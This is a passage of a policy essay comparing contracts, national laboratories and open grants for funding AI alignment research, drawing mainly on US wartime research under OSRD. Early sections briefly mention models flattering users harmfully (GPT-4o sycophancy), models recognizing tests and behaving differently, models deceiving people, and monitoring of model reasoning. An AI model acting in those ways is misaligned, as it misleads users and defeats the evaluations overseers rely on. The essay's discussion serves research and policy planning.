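# Contracts, national laboratories or open grants: how governments should organize publicly funded alignment research

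## What are the three arrangements, and what work would they carry?

Publicly funded alignment research is government-paid work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A government can organize this research in three ways. It can sign research contracts, which pay a university or firm to work on a problem the government chooses. It can build its own laboratories. Or it can give open grants, which fund research that applicants propose, after other researchers in the field judge the competing proposals (peer review). The United States tried all three on a large scale during and after the Second World War, most famously through the contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran most civilian war research from 1941. Governments that want safer AI now face a similar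 choice, but private companies build the systems, and outside researchers often need the companies' permission to study them.

### Alignment research and evaluation

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work focuses more on behavior. For example, alignment research includes finding ways to train a model out of sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to agree with whatever the user believes, even when the belief is harmful.

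Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behavior, before or after its release. In an "uplift study", for instance, researchers give two groups of people the same task, such as planning a mock cyberattack, but let only one group use the model. The difference in the groups' success measures how much the model would help a real attacker.

In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm. More generally, Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Some recent models also recognize tests and behave differently during them. An agency can order a bridge inspection because engineers agree on what one consists of. But nobody can yet specify the tests that would settle whether a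 frontier model is safe, so an agency that orders an evaluation is partly paying for research into how to evaluate.

### Three arrangements, four questions

The arrangements differ on four questions. The table gives the usual answers in the United States. Contractor-operated laboratories, which the government owns but a university, firm or nonprofit runs, have a separate row.

| Arrangement | Who picks the problem? | Who employs the researchers? | Who owns the results? | Who can stop the work? |
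|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The agency | A university or firm | Often the contractor, with a license for the government | The agency, whenever it judges that stopping serves the government |
| In-house laboratory | The agency | The government | The government | The agency, by an order to its own staff |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The agency in outline, the contractor in detail | The contractor | Varies with the operating contract | The agency, which can also replace the contractor and keep the laboratory |
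| Open grant | The applicant, within the funder's theme | Usually a university | Usually the university, with a license for the government | The agency, traditionally on narrower grounds than under a contract |

Contracts and grants have similar ownership rules. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or small business can keep the patents on what it invents with federal money from either a contract or a grant, and the government gets a license to use the invention. An agency may also let a university keep equipment bought with either kind of award.

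They have differed more in the government's power to stop the work. The standard clause for contracts with universities and nonprofits, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-5 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Educational and Other Nonprofit Institutions)* (2016), lets an official end all or part of the work after finding that this is in the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

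Grant holders have had more protection, but they may soon lose it. On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending rules, and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the rules for grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarizes the proposal. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, an agency could end an award that no longer served its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". A researcher could therefore win a grant for alignment theory under one set of priorities and lose it under the next. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, from the law firm Wiley, describes this power as a deliberate copy of the contract clause. Opponents object that such discretion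 would weaken Congress's control over spending. If the rule takes effect in that form, grant holders will still choose the problem but will hold the money on terms much closer to a contractor's.

### Where the arrangements run together

US national laboratories are usually housed in government buildings, but most of their scientists work for contractors. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists 17 national laboratories under the department, and contractors run 16 of them. Princeton University runs the plasma physics laboratory at Princeton, and the nonprofit Battelle runs Pacific Northwest. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the laboratory directors' list, NLDC (2021), shows as government-operated. Contractor operation goes back to the atomic bomb project, as the Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) recounts.

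Those 16 are among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run and have a long-term tie to one agency. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them, which together performed 17% of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024. That share is too large for FFRDCs to get only a brief mention alongside in-house laboratories.

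The National Academies' *GOCO ARL Option*, a 1990s study by a National Research Council committee, describes how the Army Research Laboratory could become government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The staff would leave the federal payroll. The contractor would hire them, set their pay, direct their daily work and buy their equipment, while the Army would issue broad directives and keep fewer than ten senior people to oversee the laboratory. The committee thought this option had the best chance of producing superior research but would make it harder to keep the research tied to what the Army needed. It also warned that audits, salary caps and other federal controls had accumulated at existing contractor-operated laboratories until much of the promised freedom was gone. A contractor-operated laboratory can therefore still be slow to hire, and its legal form is only a rough guide to how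 it operates.

Contracts and grants overlap too. Agencies often invite researchers to submit ideas and then fund the best of them by contract, so the idea behind a contract does not always come from an official. Grant funders also steer research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a long list of questions it would like applicants to take up, though it says in *Our priority research areas* that it also welcomes proposals on other problems. AISI is an in-house body with its own researchers, but it also funds outsiders, including through grants of up to £200,000 under the Challenge Fund, which it announced in *We are now the AI Security Institute*. Some of the money AISI distributes is private. OpenAI, whose models alignment researchers study, gave $7.5 million to the institute's largest grant fund, as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

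### The legal instruments in the United States

The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) sets two tests that determine which type of agreement a US agency must use.

An agency must use a procurement contract if it is mainly buying something for the government's own direct benefit or use. If it is mainly supporting a public purpose that Congress has authorized, it must use a cooperative agreement when it expects "substantial involvement" in the work and a grant when it does not.

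If an agency wants to know whether a particular model can write working malware, so that it can decide whether to use that model, it is buying a service and needs a procurement contract. If it wants universities to study why models deceive people, and will read the papers when they come out, it needs a grant. If its own scientists will help design the experiments, it needs a cooperative agreement. The difference between a grant and a cooperative agreement can be small. At the British fund, AISI's alignment staff help shape the projects they pay for and provide an expert to discuss ideas with, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. British law has its own categories, but an American agency that did the same would probably have to call its grants cooperative agreements.

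The statute allows some flexibility. An agency may decide that a procurement contract is appropriate in a specific instance, even where the purpose test does not require one. OMB may exempt whole programs, and different parts of a jointly financed project may use different instruments. A university could, for example, build a test under a grant and then run it for an agency under a contract.

The "other transaction" falls outside this scheme. *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* (Halchin, 2011) defines it as "not a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement", while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes other transactions as legally binding contracts. Both descriptions hold because an other transaction binds both sides, as any contract does, but is exempt from most government purchasing law, including the usual rules on advertising, competition and pricing. An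 official can read a short paper or hear a presentation instead of running a formal tender, and can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix. Ethics and national security rules still apply.

Only agencies with specific authority from Congress may sign such agreements. The Defense Department can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and its other-transaction actions rose from 496 in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 3,220 agreements at NASA at the end of fiscal year 2014, and has warned that the authority carries risks. The main drawback is weaker scrutiny. A losing bidder has fewer ways to challenge an award, and critics say officials have used the flexibility to pay large, established defense contractors with less oversight.

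The appeal for alignment work is clear. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that much of the expertise is now in universities, startups and AI companies, and that ordinary procedures would leave the government permanently behind. The memo proposes a consortium under an other transaction. Companies would contribute access to their models and keep full commercial rights in the results, while the government would have unlimited rights for its own purposes. The proposal has not been tried, and it would make the companies being studied members of the consortium that studies them.

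### Five kinds of work

Alignment research is too broad to assign to any one arrangement, so it is more useful to divide the work by what a researcher needs to do it.

Testing unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation. In the United States, CAISSI, a testing center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (CAISI was the center's earlier name). Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

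Some testing needs classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the correct answer, which few people may lawfully know. The same is true of some biological and cyber threats. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the founding members of a joint testing group. A single model may need both open and classified testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI's mandate as leading the unclassified evaluations, though its agreements with companies also allow for work in classified settings.

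A third kind of work is building shared test tools and standards. Developers overfit to public benchmarks, the standardized tests used to compare models, and the benchmarks soon no longer separate good models from one another. One remedy is to test models on data that developers have never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a NIST service that grades models on exclusive data. This work also includes written guidance, such as NIST's draft practices for measuring uplift, which are open for public comment until February 2027, and secure testing infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal "double-blind" system, in which the evaluator cannot access the model's internal parameters and the developer cannot find out which tests the evaluator ran. These tools are most useful when many testers trust them, so it matters who builds them.

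Applied research on training and monitoring methods aims to make models behave better or to detect when they misbehave. One project might filter weapons-related text out of the training data and check whether the resulting model lacks that knowledge. Another might use software to flag signs of misbehavior in a model's step-by-step reasoning, then measure how often the software misses them. This work requires capable models and a lot of computing power. Access to a frontier company's newest model helps but is not always essential, since researchers can run many of these experiments on models that anyone can download.

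Theoretical research needs the least equipment. Researchers use mathematics and conceptual argument to ask, for instance, what a supervisor could ever guarantee about a system more capable than itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes information theory and orders its research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. That ordering is reasonable because there is no sharp boundary between theory and applied research, and a project can move from one to the other.

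### Four yardsticks

Comparing the arrangements takes measures that someone could check against dates, budgets and documents.

Speed means both how soon work begins after an agency has a question and how soon researchers change course after a decision to do so. An arrangement can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. An agency might award a three-year grant within weeks but then have little say over the work until the money runs out, whereas a new laboratory might take two years to staff but then switch problems in an afternoon.

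Secrecy rules need to specify what must be hidden and from whom, and a blanket label of "classified" or "open" leaves out most of that. Weapons knowledge must be kept from the public and from foreign governments. A company's model parameters must be kept from its rivals, and perhaps from the evaluator. Test questions must be kept from the company being tested and out of the training data for its next model.

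Talent covers which researchers will come and what equipment they will have. Headcounts, salaries and previous employers are evidence about the researchers. Equipment deserves equal attention, because even an excellent researcher cannot do most of the applied work described above without both computing power and access to a suitable model.

Capture means bending research or its findings toward the interests of those who do the research, those it evaluates, or those who control its budget. One can test for it by listing everyone who could alter the agenda or a finding, and asking what would stop them. The list includes anyone the researchers report to. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement would give the office an opportunity to influence the center's work, but showing that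 anyone used it would take further evidence, such as a test that officials cancelled or a conclusion that changed between draft and publication.

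## How did the United States buy research by contract during the Second World War?

The American contract system began in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. The engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, asked President Franklin Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt agreed on June 12 and created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on June 27, with Bush as chair. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the committee's eight members were its first staff: Bush, the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the head of Bell Labs, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the commissioner of patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy.

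The committee had authority both to do research itself and to buy it, and at its first meeting, on July 2, 1940, it decided to buy. This was a radical choice at the time, because outside agriculture the federal government paid for very little research beyond its own laboratories. Many academics liked it that way because they feared that public money would steer their work. Earlier plans for large-scale support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed accountability. The approaching war made it urgent for both sides to settle that dispute. Contracts also let the committee use existing laboratories and research teams.

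NDRC signed more than 200 contracts in its first year. But it could only show that a device was practical, after which the Army or Navy had to develop and manufacture it, and it had no responsibility for military medicine. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) addressed both gaps by creating OSRD on June 28, 1941. The order gave the power to sign contracts to a single director, and Bush took the post. NDRC now recommended contracts to him, and a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) did the same for medicine. Committee members served without pay. Contracts were OSRD's main instrument, but the order also directed OSRD to use the government's own laboratories where they were available.

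Spending grew from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. By mid-1946 the total had passed $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 prices). The safer count of contracts is probably 2,254, with 461 contractors. Gross and Sampat reached it by transcribing the contract records for *America, Jump-started* (2020), a statistical study of the program's long-run effects, and they use it again in a later summary. Elsewhere they put the number at more than 2,500, but the groups they list there (1,500 from NDRC, 570 from CMR and roughly 100 for uranium research) come to fewer than 2,200. OSRD itself stayed small, with about 1,500 personnel at its peak, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees.

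### From an idea to a signed contract

NDRC's specialists worked on problems such as how to help soldiers see in the dark. A request for this kind of research could come from an officer, an Allied government, or one of NDRC's sections, which were small groups of civilian experts in particular fields. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs started in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem at first hand. The section turned the idea into a basic proposal, with a plan of action, possible contractors, and an estimated cost and duration.

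To find contractors, NDRC surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 about their facilities, research staff and current projects. It kept the resulting directory, known within the agency as "the Bible", up to date throughout the war. After Pearl Harbor it made a similar survey of industry. The division in charge of a project looked for whoever could deliver outstanding results soonest, which usually meant an institution that needed few new people or machines. According to Gross and Sampat's earlier draft, *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), the division also tried to spread the work around and to keep future production out of areas short of labor. It used cost only as a tiebreaker. This method favored institutions that were already strong, and a few of them received much of the money.

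The division then worked out a formal proposal with the contractor it had chosen. The committee met weekly to vote on these proposals. Members wanted assurance that the contractor would do the work well, which a good reputation could provide. Bush made the final decision, and he could approve an urgent request immediately. A project could pass review within a week.

After approval, OSRD could send a letter of intent, and contractors almost always started work based on that letter. The signed contract followed weeks or months later. Its term was short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well.

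Because of the letter of intent, negotiating terms did not delay research. Short contracts protected the government, because OSRD could let a disappointing project lapse without breaking a contract. CMR's procedure was closer to a grant competition. It mostly waited for researchers to propose projects and relied on expert panels to grade them.

Many of these details come from the administrative history of OSRD that Irvin Stewart, its executive secretary, published in 1948. Stewart knew the procedure as well as anyone, but he had helped to run it, so his account is better evidence of how OSRD intended the system to work than of how often it worked that way.

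### Loose duties and generous overhead

OSRD deliberately kept the description of the work in its contracts vague. A contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a stated problem and to deliver a final report by a set date. The contractor chose the method and did not have to produce a working device. Bush called this "giving a man his head". The historian Fox, whom Gross and Sampat cite, described the agreements as "part contract and part grant".

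That description is accurate. The agency chose the problem, as it would under any research contract, but the researcher had much of the freedom of a grant holder. Such terms suit work that the buyer cannot specify in advance, which currently includes evaluating AI models. An agency could name a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and leave the contractor to design the tests. But the agency would have little to enforce, because a contractor that worked diligently and learned nothing useful would still have met its obligations.

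NDRC paid contractors on a principle of "no gain, no loss". Overhead was difficult to cover this way because no single project causes costs such as buildings and administration. NDRC settled on flat overhead rates of 50% of labor costs for universities and 100% for firms. A university that spent $100,000 on wages for a project would receive another $50,000 for overhead, and a firm would receive another $100,000. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) explains these generous rates as a way to make it worthwhile for institutions to lend out their best people.

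The flat overhead rates were simple and helped work start quickly, but they were inaccurate. OSRD later moved universities to a sliding scale, with lower rates for those that held more contracts, and began to reimburse firms for the overhead shown in their own accounts. After the war, its accountants reviewed the largest contractors and found that about half had received too much for overhead, 40% had broken even and 10% had received too little.

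### Who owned the inventions?

Patents caused more trouble than money did. The NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the reasoning that the public was paying and should therefore own the results. Several firms refused to sign.

Stewart thought they had a case. NDRC was asking companies to take their best researchers off company projects and lend them at cost. The government's problem was often close to the company's regular business, and the solution might be a small adaptation of something the company had spent years developing. Under the first clause, the government could have barred a company from using its own employees' invention and licensed that invention to a competitor. A frontier AI company that lent its safety researchers to a government today would have similar worries, since methods for controlling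 a model can also make it a better product.

After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, called the "long form." The patents volume of the atomic bomb project's official history, Manhattan District (1946), reprints it. The contractor had to report all inventions it made under the contract and had the first right to patent them. If it patented an invention, it owned the patent, and the government received a free and irrevocable license for military, naval and national defense purposes. If it declined, the government could file for the patent and own it, while the contractor kept a license to use the invention.

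The long form also gave the government an option to buy a license to inventions the company had already made, but only on reasonable terms and with royalties. NDRC had wanted free use of the new inventions for all government purposes but did not get it. A civilian agency with a peacetime use for a contractor's invention would have had to negotiate separately.

The original approach survived as the "short form", a single paragraph that left every decision about patents to the government's contracting officer. In practice, the officer could still leave rights with a contractor whose own know-how had led to the invention. Most industrial contractors got the long form. OSRD used the short form for medical research and where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, as it did at the big university laboratories. It also switched its uranium contracts from the long form to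 the short form once an atomic bomb looked possible.

The choice of clause probably affected who took part. Many firms in the malaria program never signed formal contracts, and Gross and Sampat suggest that the short form may have put them off. The long form's basic terms have lasted longer and resemble those of the Bayh-Dole Act.

### The Radiation Laboratory

Radar, which locates distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them, became NDRC's largest program. Scientists understood the principle before the war, but equipment that used very short waves was too primitive for military use. In the fall of 1940 a British delegation brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that could generate such waves at high power. NDRC decided to build a laboratory to develop radar that used it.

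The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) chose MIT for its radar laboratory because MIT had a handful of scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to both the ocean and an airport for testing. To hide the laboratory's purpose, NDRC called it the Radiation Laboratory. About 20 scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, began work on November 10, 1940, several months before MIT and the government had a final contract. By January 1941 they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings. In February the Army asked them to make experimental sets for its planes.

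The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people, more than twice as many as OSRD itself, and supported work on over 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar equipment, over five times what OSRD spent on all research.

Somebody proposed splitting the microwave work among several universities, because the laboratory seemed too large to run efficiently. NDRC refused because it thought a split would harm security and coordination, since the parts of a radar system depend on one another. But it did move the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard, under a separate contract, because that work had different aims and security requirements. The Harvard laboratory grew to about 800 people.

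Manufacturing proved harder than NDRC had expected. The original plan was for researchers to give a rough working model to a company, which would then produce it in quantity. But few companies had the experience for this, and hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and training. Instead, a company sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings, and the laboratory and the company built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. In the last years of the war, the manufacturer's engineers often stayed with a project from start to finish.

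Legally, the Radiation Laboratory was a research contract, but in most other respects it was a new national laboratory on a university campus. It shows that a government can start such a laboratory quickly by asking an existing institution to host it. It is much weaker evidence for spreading contracts across many independent teams, which NDRC had declined to do.

### Penicillin

The penicillin program is harder to credit to contracts. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the active substance a decade later. The team could not make enough of it for human trials, so in 1941 Florey came to the United States for help. Manufacturers could produce it by growing the mold on a large scale, or chemists could work out the structure of the molecule and synthesize it.

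CMR focused its research on synthesizing penicillin. It enlisted nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several of the firms were already working on the problem, so CMR gave them unfunded token contracts, mainly to help them share information and license one another's patents. Some of the scientists promised results within months, but the effort failed. The chemistry was harder than they had expected, British and American teams did not share enough information, and chemists struggled to get enough penicillin to study. The government shut the program down once production from mold had succeeded. What the chemists had learned still helped researchers develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

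For penicillin from mold, CMR acted mostly as a broker. A Department of Agriculture laboratory worked to raise the yield, while firms such as Merck, Squibb and Pfizer paid for their own work on production methods. CMR persuaded reluctant firms to join, passed information among the firms, and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. Other wartime agencies helped the firms obtain equipment and build plants. The table shows the result, using Gross and Sampat's figures and their rule of thumb that one patient needed about a million units.

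| Date | Monthly output (units) | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion | Nearly 650,000 |

During the same program, the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1, which cut the cost of penicillin for one patient from about $200 to under $10. Gross and Sampat write that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians. Their output figures make 1944 more plausible, since enough penicillin for 425 patients a month would not have met that need.

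Backing both routes was sensible when nobody knew which would work, but it may have discouraged investment in growing mold. Firms reportedly hesitated to build the expensive plants required because a successful synthesis would have made them worthless.

CMR contributed directly through clinical testing. It obtained penicillin from the producers, at first for free and later at cost. A committee of the National Research Council then gave the drug to hospitals in exchange for detailed case reports, which covered more than 10,000 patients. These results helped persuade the military to adopt the drug widely. But the research that CMR organized most intensively failed, while the successful work depended on a government laboratory and on companies spending their own money.

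### Scientists in the field

A device that worked in the laboratory could still fail when soldiers used it. Military testers often designed their own trials, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from the results. OSRD eventually found that it had to send some scientists along with the devices, and set up an Office of Field Service to organize this.

Radiation Laboratory staff worked at the front and at Army and Navy bases. They explored how commanders might use radar, solved installation and maintenance problems, and trained the operators. The laboratory also ran a branch in Britain. Its staff could therefore learn about faults from the people who used the sets and revise a design while still developing it. Field scientists also tried to keep troops from giving up on a device after early bugs, and from relying on it for jobs it could not do.

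Complaints from the field could redirect research, as they did with malaria. Soldiers were reluctant to take atabrine, an existing drug, because of its side effects. CMR investigated whether these came from the drug itself or from the way American firms made it, while also looking for alternatives. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, including some that firms submitted in confidence. The search produced chloroquine, which became a major malaria drug after the war but came too late for the troops, who benefited instead from the work on atabrine. After researchers found atabrine safe and effective in 1943, General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his soldiers to use it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

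This kind of feedback depended on a customer that knew what it needed and could order its own people to adopt the results. Even then there were problems. The military officers who served as contacts for each project changed jobs often, OSRD's own divisions fought over projects such as radar-guided guns, and the Naval Research Laboratory regarded NDRC as a competitor. Alignment research would be harder to get adopted, because frontier companies would have to put most of the findings into practice. An agency that pays for a better way to monitor models cannot order a company to use it unless the law gives the agency that power.

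### Insiders' claims and long-run effects

People who ran OSRD or worked for it wrote much of its history. Besides Stewart's account, there is *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), first published soon after the war. James Phinney Baxter, OSRD's official historian, wrote the book, and Bush wrote the foreword. Gross and Sampat rely on these works but advise caution because the authors may have had policy agendas. Bush, for example, was arguing at the end of the war for generous public funding of science with little government control.

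Baxter nevertheless makes a rare comparison with countries that organized war research differently. In the early years of the war, Germany confined this research mostly to military and war-industry laboratories and left out academic scientists. Japan's Army and Navy gave small grants to individual scientists, but Baxter thought contracts with universities would have allowed "mass attacks on war problems". Both countries fell behind in radar. A reader could take this as evidence that contracts work better than either in-house laboratories or grants.

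The failures of German and Japanese war research are not good evidence for the American contract system, because so much else differed. Germany expected a short war, drafted thousands of scientists, and stopped basic research on radar from 1940 to 1942 on Hitler's orders. The Japanese services distrusted civilian scientists and withheld information from them. They also distrusted each other, and each built its own system for identifying planes by radar, so Army equipment could not tell a friendly Navy plane from an enemy one. Better contracts would not have fixed these problems. Britain's experience also makes it harder to credit the contract system. In a foreword to the 1968 edition, Bush described British war research as fragmented among many groups and dependent on money that came through the military, yet the British supplied the magnetron on which the American radar program depended.

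The best quantitative evidence concerns what happened after the war. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat ask whether places that did more OSRD research went on to become more inventive. Their unit is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculate an "OSRD rate", the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then follow patenting from 1930 to 1970 with this equation:

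$$\ln(\text{Patents}_{ict}) = \sum_{t=1931}^{1970} \beta_t \, \ln(\text{OSRD rate}_{ic}) \cdot \text{Year}_t + \alpha_{ic} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

Here *i* is the county, *c* the field and *t* the year. The term α accounts for permanent differences between clusters, δ accounts for national changes over time, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, β, measures how strongly a cluster's OSRD rate is associated with its patenting in a given year, compared with 1930. If OSRD had merely picked clusters that were already pulling ahead, β would have been rising before the war.

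Clusters with high and low OSRD rates had similar patenting trends until 1940. Patenting in the high-rate clusters then surged during the war, dropped briefly when it ended, and then grew rapidly. Doubling the OSRD rate was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

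Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for the growth and were left with agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled people in a field to gather where others already are. New firms started up in these clusters, and existing firms moved research there. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions did not explain the growth, and neither did patents by OSRD's own contractors. The effect was about as large in places that received little government research money after the war as in places that received a lot. The whole effect came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

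The estimates have limits even as a measure of OSRD's effect. OSRD did not choose contractors at random, so the similar trends before the war support a causal interpretation but do not prove it. Some of the growth may also have been patenting that moved from other places, since patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD work. But relocation within the country probably does not explain all of the growth, because American patenting in the fields that OSRD funded most heavily also grew by over 40% relative to patenting in Britain and France.

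The study compares places that received more OSRD money with places that received less, not different ways of spending it, which is the larger problem for a government choosing between contracts, laboratories and grants. No group of counties received similar sums for similar work through open grants or in-house laboratories, so nobody can say whether those would have done worse. Gross and Sampat similarly acknowledge that, "lacking a counterfactual", they cannot tell whether OSRD's preference for elite institutions was the most efficient choice. The data also cannot separate contracts from laboratories. In Middlesex County, the most dramatic case, the contract money went largely into two big central laboratories, one at MIT and one at Harvard.

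## What did government-owned laboratories add during and after the war?

During the war, civil servants staffed some government laboratories, such as the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the National Bureau of Standards, and the Agriculture Department's laboratory at Peoria, Illinois. Universities and companies ran others, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, on government-owned sites.

### Laboratories staffed by civil servants

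The in-house laboratories helped most where they already had a relevant skill. The Peoria laboratory could help with penicillin because its staff already knew how to grow mold at high yields, a skill the Agriculture Department had not acquired with antibiotics in mind. The Naval Research Laboratory had a similar head start in radar. According to Gross and Sampat, much of the early American radar experimentation took place there, at the Army Signal Corps and at a private laboratory in Tuxedo Park, New York.

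Vannevar Bush expected existing laboratories to resent a newcomer. In his June 1940 proposal, he promised that NDRC would supplement the work of the Army and Navy without replacing it, and he repeated this in his first meetings with the heads of both services. Relations with the Army were good, but the Naval Research Laboratory treated NDRC as a competitor. In response, Bush won over other Navy offices and eventually prevailed. Even so, the laboratory worked with NDRC on jamming enemy radar after Pearl Harbor. But government research groups kept competing for influence, money and, above all, scientists.

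The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, supplied the first head of the uranium program.

### The uranium program

In the late 1930s, physicists found that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, and that one split might set off others in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to act, and in 1939 he appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the Bureau's director. NDRC absorbed the committee in June 1940. Briggs first asked for money to measure the basic constants of fission, and that fall several universities and two federal agencies began the work under contract.

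NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether the research had any military use, so they appointed a review committee of physicists who were not deeply involved in the work. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but thought useful results would probably take years. Briggs then asked to triple the spending and wrote more than a dozen new contracts. The program's budget was still only a few hundred thousand dollars.

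This slow start is weak evidence against in-house laboratories. The head of an in-house laboratory was in charge, but universities did much of the research, and some of the doubts came from NDRC's own leaders. The outside review offers a more useful lesson, because governments could use one under any of the three arrangements to decide whether a neglected line of work deserves more money.

By October 1941, British and American results had persuaded many of the physicists that a bomb was feasible. Bush took the decision to Roosevelt, warning him that the evidence came only from laboratory experiments and that nobody knew whether separating uranium at full scale would work. Roosevelt told him to proceed. OSRD then concentrated the research at Columbia under Harold Urey, at Berkeley under Ernest Lawrence and at Chicago under Arthur Compton.

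The main difficulty was obtaining the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can be used in a bomb. Scientists could either separate it from the rest or build a reactor, then called a pile, to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. In May 1942 five methods of obtaining the material were running "neck and neck."

| Method | How it worked | Status by mid-1943 |
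|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spin uranium gas so that heavier molecules move outward | Dropped |
| Gaseous diffusion | Push uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster | Still in use |
| Electromagnetic | Bend a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets, so that lighter atoms curve more sharply | Still in use |
| Graphite pile | Make plutonium in a reactor that uses graphite to slow the neutrons | Still in use |
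| Heavy-water pile | Make plutonium in a reactor that uses heavy water to slow the neutrons | Dropped, or about to be |

The military feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and that even a short delay could be catastrophic. Briggs, Compton, Lawrence and Urey therefore proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before anyone had proved that any of them worked. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army do the construction. The Chicago team produced the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942, but its experimental pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

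On May 1, 1943, OSRD transferred its fission work to the Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Groves turned the research groups toward engineering and production and recruited industrial companies to run the production sites.

Gross and Sampat give different totals for what OSRD spent on fission. They write that it issued more than 100 contracts worth $19 million, but one of their tables lists $18.1 million in authorizations, and another, which compares research programs, lists $14.4 million. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures count what OSRD authorized and the lowest counts what it committed in contracts. By any of these figures, OSRD's fission research came to less than 1% of the roughly $2 billion that the bomb project cost.

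### Why bomb design moved to one site

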